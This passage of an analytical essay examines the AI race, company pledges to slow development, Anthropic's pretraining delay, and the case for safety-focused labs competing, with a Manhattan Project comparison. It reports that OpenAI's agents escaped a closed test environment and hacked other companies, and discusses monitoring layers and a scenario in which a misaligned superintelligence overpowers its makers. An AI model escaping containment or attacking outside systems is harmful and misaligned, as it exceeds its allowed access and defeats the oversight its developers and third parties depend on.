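John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave such a reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", meaning that people at each company would know the others saw the need too. He also wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI, another signatory, went further, saying in a remark quoted by Axios that survival required coordination to slow the race.

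In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which complicates the claim that no company can stop alone. A company can evidently halt for a while when it considers the reason serious enough. But the signatories were concerned with a slowdown that would require a greater sacrifice, for the sake of dangers that hadn't yet caused much harm.

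### From the September essay to the White House

In September, Amodei proposed a three-part plan. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access but left the limits on pace to joint action.

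Embedded evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises. In the earlier example, raising the share of breaches detected from half to all made an empty pledge informative. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and he wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. The arrangement takes up staff time, reduces secrecy and produces embarrassing findings every year, which makes it an instalment cost in CSET's terms.

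Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf was more sceptical, noting that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

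- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

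The accord is almost as uninformative about a company's aims as the pledge that every team signs. Six companies with very different records and businesses all accepted it, and there are no penalties for breaking it. It also doesn't limit how fast they work, which is why it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. The accord could become more informative if the outside auditors publish their findings, because a company that ignores its promises would then have more to lose.

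On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A listing adds shareholders who may press for speed, so staying private could protect a careful company. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking private investment at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and private investors want returns too. The delay would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's aims if it had left the company short of money.

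Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A profit-first company with the same beliefs would have included this warning too, even though it might put off investors. Companies list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment projects. Amodei said that no particular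 incident had prompted the delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The purpose is to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI.

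Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). By a rough estimate using Gan's parameter values, if one of three equally placed labs loses six weeks outright, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 per cent. Two percentage points of a prize that may be worth trillions is a lot of money, though a win-first team might accept that loss for a good enough reputation. The true loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep preparing while it waits, or larger, if an early lead helps a lab get further ahead.

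A six-week delay also means more lost progress when research is moving faster. If a company's models were improving twice as fast as a year before, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors at Anthropic too. That supports his description of the delay as substantial, but it also means that Anthropic's own development was accelerating while it called for a slowdown.

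Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading may reflect other things, including relief that the company had a plan. But if shareholders as a group gained from the announcement, it was not a costly signal to them, and a profit-first company might have made it too. Anthropic can't have made the announcement to help sell shares in its record $81 billion share sale, because it had completed that sale 11 days earlier.

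Some delays are also involuntary. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials objected to its capabilities, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. To test this claim, outsiders would need to know what the company gave up with each decision and whether it had a choice.

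### Four explanations

The gap between what the companies say and what they do has at least four possible explanations. They may not mean what they say. They may mean it, but feel unable to act on it while others are racing. They may have changed their minds about the danger. Or they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone and see no point in going much further alone. These explanations lead to different expectations:

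| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | The company keeps promises while they are cheap, and its private documents contradict its public ones |
| Sincere aims bent by competition | Its safeguards loosen when rivals catch up and tighten when its lead grows |
| Changed beliefs | Its conduct changes after new evidence of danger, whatever its position in the race |
| A wish for common rules | It accepts enforceable rules even when they would cost it its lead |

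Amodei says his position on slowing AI changed mainly because his beliefs did. He thought slowing AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because research suddenly accelerated and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two would be useful. The order of events fits his account, since the acceleration and the attack came in the summer and his essay came in September.

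Self-interest could also explain the same dates. Over the same year, Anthropic moved into the lead, and a leader has more to gain from a common slowdown than a company trying to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's support for rules that require so little sacrifice is weak evidence about its aims, even if the rules are good.

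The reasons for the policy changes are also hard to determine. In February, Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, but in November it delayed a model alone. Competitive pressure may explain both decisions, since Anthropic was leading by November and could delay more easily. The summer's evidence may also have changed minds. That explanation will look much stronger if Anthropic loses its lead and still delays models that aren't ready. It will also help to know whether training starts in January because the alignment and security work is finished or only because the date has arrived.

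Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model can help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. By Gan's figures, a lab that lost 14 days while its rivals lost none would still have almost a 33 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 29 or 30 per cent if it lost 60 to 90 days. A rule that delayed every lab equally would not change their chances. A careful company would therefore do less alone than it asks of everyone, but so would an insincere company, which could take credit for proposing a long wait while expecting no such law.

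The proposed law's content offers somewhat better evidence. Amodei would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Ortutay reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Mowshowitz, he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and would leave AI companies liable for harm even when they comply with the law. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would have little reason to ask for those last two terms. Still, supporting them in an essay is much easier than supporting them in negotiations over a bill, where Anthropic would have to decide what to give up.

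Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. An agreement between competitors to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is normally suspect under American antitrust law. Felstead argues that even the possibility of an investigation may deter useful cooperation, and Amodei says that, for this reason, some of the most effective forms of coordination would need government support. This explanation is convenient for the companies because it shifts responsibility away from them, but Anthropic was asking regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, two years before Karpf judged it to be winning.

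Antitrust law doesn't explain everything the companies leave undone. They can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information. A company can also slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law. Before it knows whether it will be ahead or behind, it can publish the conditions under which it would join a slowdown. A detailed promise, with outside evaluators to judge whether the conditions had been met, would be much harder for a win-first company to imitate than another statement of concern.

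## The case for joining the race in order to make it safer

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who feared what AGI might do and decided to build it anyway. Sam Altman gave his reason in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Announcing its founding that December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

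Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work where people train large models, because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Ordinary access to a finished model is not enough for tasks like studying its inner workings. Anthropic has since called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika quotes in a critical comment on the forum Hacker News.

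Amodei adds that a careful company can change how its competitors behave. If so, it could reduce the danger without coming first. He is not proposing that the company hurry to finish a safe AI before anyone else finishes an unsafe one.

Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not this team joins.
2. A team that cares about safety can reach the front of the field.
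3. Once there, it will take more care than the team it displaces.
4. Its entry will help more than it hurts by speeding up the others.
5. It will keep its aims under commercial pressure.
6. Extra care by the winner can prevent a disaster.

### "It's going to happen anyway"

Altman gave no evidence in his email that AI was unstoppable, and whether it can be stopped depends partly on what people like him decide. Suppose five teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building AGI by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent, and it falls only to 76 per cent if one team withdraws. Each team can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little, although nobody would build AGI if all five withdrew.

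This doesn't make the premise false for a team that can decide only for itself. But a team that relies on the premise should welcome anything that would make it false, such as an agreement to stop together. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of rival companies backed the call within days. Their support weakens the claim that rivals will continue at full speed whatever happens, though a slower race could still end in AGI.

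Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Someone who wants AGI for its benefits might join the race even if the world could stop it, so Amodei's case depends less on AGI being inevitable than Altman's did in 2015.

Between states, the belief that others will build superintelligence may start the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference is harder to believe in 2026, when the leading companies are developing their most advanced systems and their commercial products together.

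Even if AGI is bound to come, a new team can make it come sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

### Getting to the front

Two companies have shown that a team founded in the name of safety can catch up with the leaders. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later. Anthropic launched a chatbot a few months after ChatGPT and spent about three years catching up, according to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail. Most teams with good intentions don't get close to this far. Hardly any of the 45 AGI projects in Baum's 2017 survey are close to the leaders today.

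Catching up also drew OpenAI into the competition it had hoped to stay out of. In November 2015, Greg Brockman wanted it to enter the field "as a neutral group". On launch day, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone. By February, Musk was writing that they would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless they hired the best people.

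It is less clear that a team has to lead. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. These are reasons to be close to the front. Amodei accepts in a footnote that a company can influence the others without leading, though less strongly. But a close follower probably puts less pressure on the leader to hurry.

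### Whom the careful team displaces

OpenAI's founders feared Google mainly for what it might do with AGI. In 2016 Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Altman planned to spread the technology widely. Neither the complaint nor the plan is evidence that Google would have taken fewer precautions.

In late 2020 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a move many OpenAI employees saw as a rebuke to Altman's approach. Anthropic thus set out to be more careful than OpenAI, whose own founders had wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". In spring 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which is some evidence that it was more careful.

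However, a new team can be safer than the lab its founders left and still make that lab more dangerous. If a lab's most cautious researchers leave to found a competitor, it loses the people who were most likely to object to a hasty release. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI became more dangerous in this way.

Rivals can also displace the careful team. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military uses AI. Altman responded by announcing an OpenAI deal for classified defence work, according to To Vima. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued. A company's limits on how customers use its AI have less effect when those customers can buy from a rival.

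### Faster rivals

Reuters found unusually direct evidence that Anthropic, a careful newcomer, sped up its rival OpenAI while still keeping its own chatbot, Claude, from the public. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, at least three months ahead of the earlier plan. Four people familiar with the events gave Reuters this account.

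ChatGPT's release then led large technology companies to rush out their own chatbots, which *ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023) describes as an "arms race". Google launched Bard in March 2023. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

Launching one product three months earlier is a modest change, and another company might soon have released something similar. OpenAI already had most of the technology, so the earlier launch did not in itself make AI more advanced. The investment and attention that ChatGPT attracted probably had a larger effect.

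Later entrants had similar effects. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote, "We will pull up some releases", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. DeepSeek had not entered to make AI safer, but rivals react to a good product whatever its maker's motives. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati report that OpenAI's leaders were shocked when an Anthropic model outperformed theirs in internal coding tests. After Anthropic improved its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Anthropic also reacts to OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because OpenAI was succeeding with them.

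Some of Anthropic's founders had sped up the field before the company existed. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that AI models improve predictably with more size and training data. The team then led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. In 2023, Anthropic's policy was generally not to publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. But competitors can see from a product what is possible even if its maker keeps the method secret, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

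Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objects that the 2023 document does not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would face. He also asks why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer is what he calls the race to the top, in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers, so its competitors adopt them.

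### Copied safeguards

Other companies have copied at least one of Anthropic's practices, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first published policy of its kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. They say these frameworks provided a foundation for state laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

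It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to test their models for severe risks and to add safeguards where necessary. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. Governments organised the summit, so the other companies may have been responding to them as much as to Anthropic. The laws are the best evidence for a race to the top, because they also bind companies that would not have copied a careful rival.

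Companies can copy weaker rules as well. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies measure risk against competitors' models, so one company's laxity can spread to others. Williams and Freund worry that companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But in the same policy revision, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

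The claim that Anthropic's entry has helped more than it hurt is unproven. Its entry sped up the race, as shown by products that came out early and staff who changed projects. Competitors have copied Anthropic mostly in written policies, and nobody can point to a disaster that one of those policies prevented.

### Keeping the aim

OpenAI offers a longer record of whether a safety-minded team keeps its aims. It started as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It later took investors but capped their returns to reduce its incentive to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. According to Euronews (2026), its 2026 principles also leave out the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.

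Even the founding statement has changed slightly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted it on launch day as saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now has "as possible". An editor may have cut "safely" for style, so this change proves little, whereas the cap and the promise were real constraints.

In 2015, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within days. This showed how little the board could do against determined staff and investors, although the dispute was not over whether to release a dangerous system. While Altman was out, directors briefly talked to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. A merger would have ended one of the main rivalries in the race,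 but reports of the idea infuriated many OpenAI employees.

Anthropic is under similar pressure. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. The next month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared falling behind. A defender could reply that dropping a promise is different from giving up an aim. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change, decided that being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it also implies that competitors strongly influence how much care a safety-first team can take.

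Even a small yearly risk that a team permanently loses its priorities adds up over a long race. At 10 per cent a year, the team has only a 53 per cent chance of still having them after six years, which is about as long as Anthropic has existed.

### When care is not enough

Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He therefore rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

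Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no developer can currently build superintelligence safely, however careful it is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, argues that developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, without writing its goals themselves, and that they cannot tell what it would pursue once it had options it didn't have in training. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own ends and leave no survivors, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they normally do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome would be the same whichever team built superintelligence with current methods, so they want an international ban.

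In 2023, Anthropic took seriously a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Its role would then be to gather evidence and warn others. In an optimistic scenario, existing safety methods would already be largely sufficient. Extra care by the winner of the race matters most if the difficulty of safety falls between these extremes.

The case for joining the race depends on whether developers can learn from weaker systems how to control much stronger ones. Anthropic bases its research on the assumption that they can. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons to fail when an AI first becomes able to overpower its makers. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic has also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems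 exist, so the evidence that should make the company stop could come too late.

Events so far fit either view. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has also had incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though less severe. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Trent regards such warnings as marketing. If the estimate is sincere, Hubinger expects a substantial danger to remain despite Anthropic's efforts.

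Careful engineering also leaves some dangers in place. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence has to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the system and prevent whoever runs it from seizing power at home. If the state had an independent 80 per cent chance of managing each, its chance of managing all three would be about 51 per cent. If careful engineering raised the chance of keeping control to 95 per cent, the chance of managing all three would rise only to about 61 per cent.

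### How likely the entrant must be to win

Suppose the disaster risk is 20 per cent if a careful team stays out of the race. If it joins and wins, the risk is 10 per cent. If it joins and doesn't win, the risk is 22 per cent because the others have hurried. With p as its chance of winning, the risk after it joins is:

10p + 22(1 − p) per cent

This is below 20 per cent when p is above 2/12, or 17 per cent. In general, the team needs a chance of at least:

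harm if it loses ÷ (harm if it loses + benefit if it wins)

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Risk if the entrant wins | Risk if it doesn't | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10% | 22% | 17% |
| Rivals speed up more | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| The entrant is only slightly more careful | 17% | 22% | 40% |
| It has an even chance of losing its aims before it wins | 16% | 22% | 33% |
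| Rivals copy its safeguards | 10% | 19% | None |

Three equally placed labs would each have a 33 per cent chance of winning. In the main example, that is well above the chance an entrant needs for joining to make the race safer. It is only just enough if rivals speed up more than in that example, or if the entrant may lose its aims. If both are true, the entrant needs a 67 per cent chance of winning.

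In the last row, the benefit of copying outweighs the harm from haste, so the entrant makes the race safer even if it is certain to lose. Amodei claims roughly this for the race to the top. Similarly, in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model with one careful team, that team won only 22 per cent of the time but made its rival much more careful. Whether entry helps in the races the entrant loses therefore matters more than the entrant's exact chance of winning.

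A team also needs a higher chance of winning to justify joining if Yudkowsky and Soares might be right. Suppose that if they are right, only a worldwide stop can prevent disaster, and the team's entry makes such a stop 5 percentage points less likely. If they are wrong, the main example applies. A team that gives their view a 30 per cent chance of being right then needs a 35 per cent chance of winning, and a team that gives it a 50 per cent chance needs 58 per cent. A team that thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to be right should stay out even if it is certain to win.

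The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own. Teams that overestimate their chances of winning or how careful they would be are the most likely to join, much as the most optimistic team is the most likely to launch under the unilateralist's curse.

### The physicists who feared a German bomb

Altman called his plan a "Manhattan Project for AI". Many scientists joined the original Manhattan Project for a similar reason. Some were refugees from Nazi Europe who believed that Germany would build a bomb and that someone else should build one first.

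By 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. The scientists could not have known this, and their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938 and Germany seemed to have a head start. But most of the work took place after Germany had largely stopped competing. American investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944.

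Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat asked to go home once he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

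Most of the others stayed. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that its staff had never pushed harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered. The physicist Robert Wilson said decades later that he could not understand why he hadn't walked away at that point, and that the idea was not in the air.

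Some scientists tried to influence how the bomb would be used. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, wrote a petition in July 1945 against using it on Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the petition, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. The scientists who joined the project had great influence over whether the bomb would work but very little over how it was used.

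The project also helped the Soviet Union, which it had not been set up to race, build a bomb sooner. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Spies at Los Alamos later passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

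The comparison is too harsh on AI companies in some respects. The physicists worked for an army in wartime and could only resign, while the head of a company can delay a model, as Amodei did in November 2026. A bomb also has no aims, so its builders' care had little effect on the harm it did when used. If AGI's behaviour depends on how its developers train it, a careful developer can achieve more than a careful bomb designer could.

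In other respects the AI companies are in a harder position. The physicists had no shareholders, and Germany's defeat clearly showed that their original reason for joining no longer applied. In AI, the feared winner has changed over time, from Google in Altman's email to authoritarian states in Amodei's essays, and can always change again. Anthropic's condition for stopping depends on whether anyone can build AI safely, so a rival's withdrawal would not meet it. A team that joins because it fears a rival could decide in advance what news about that rival would make it leave.
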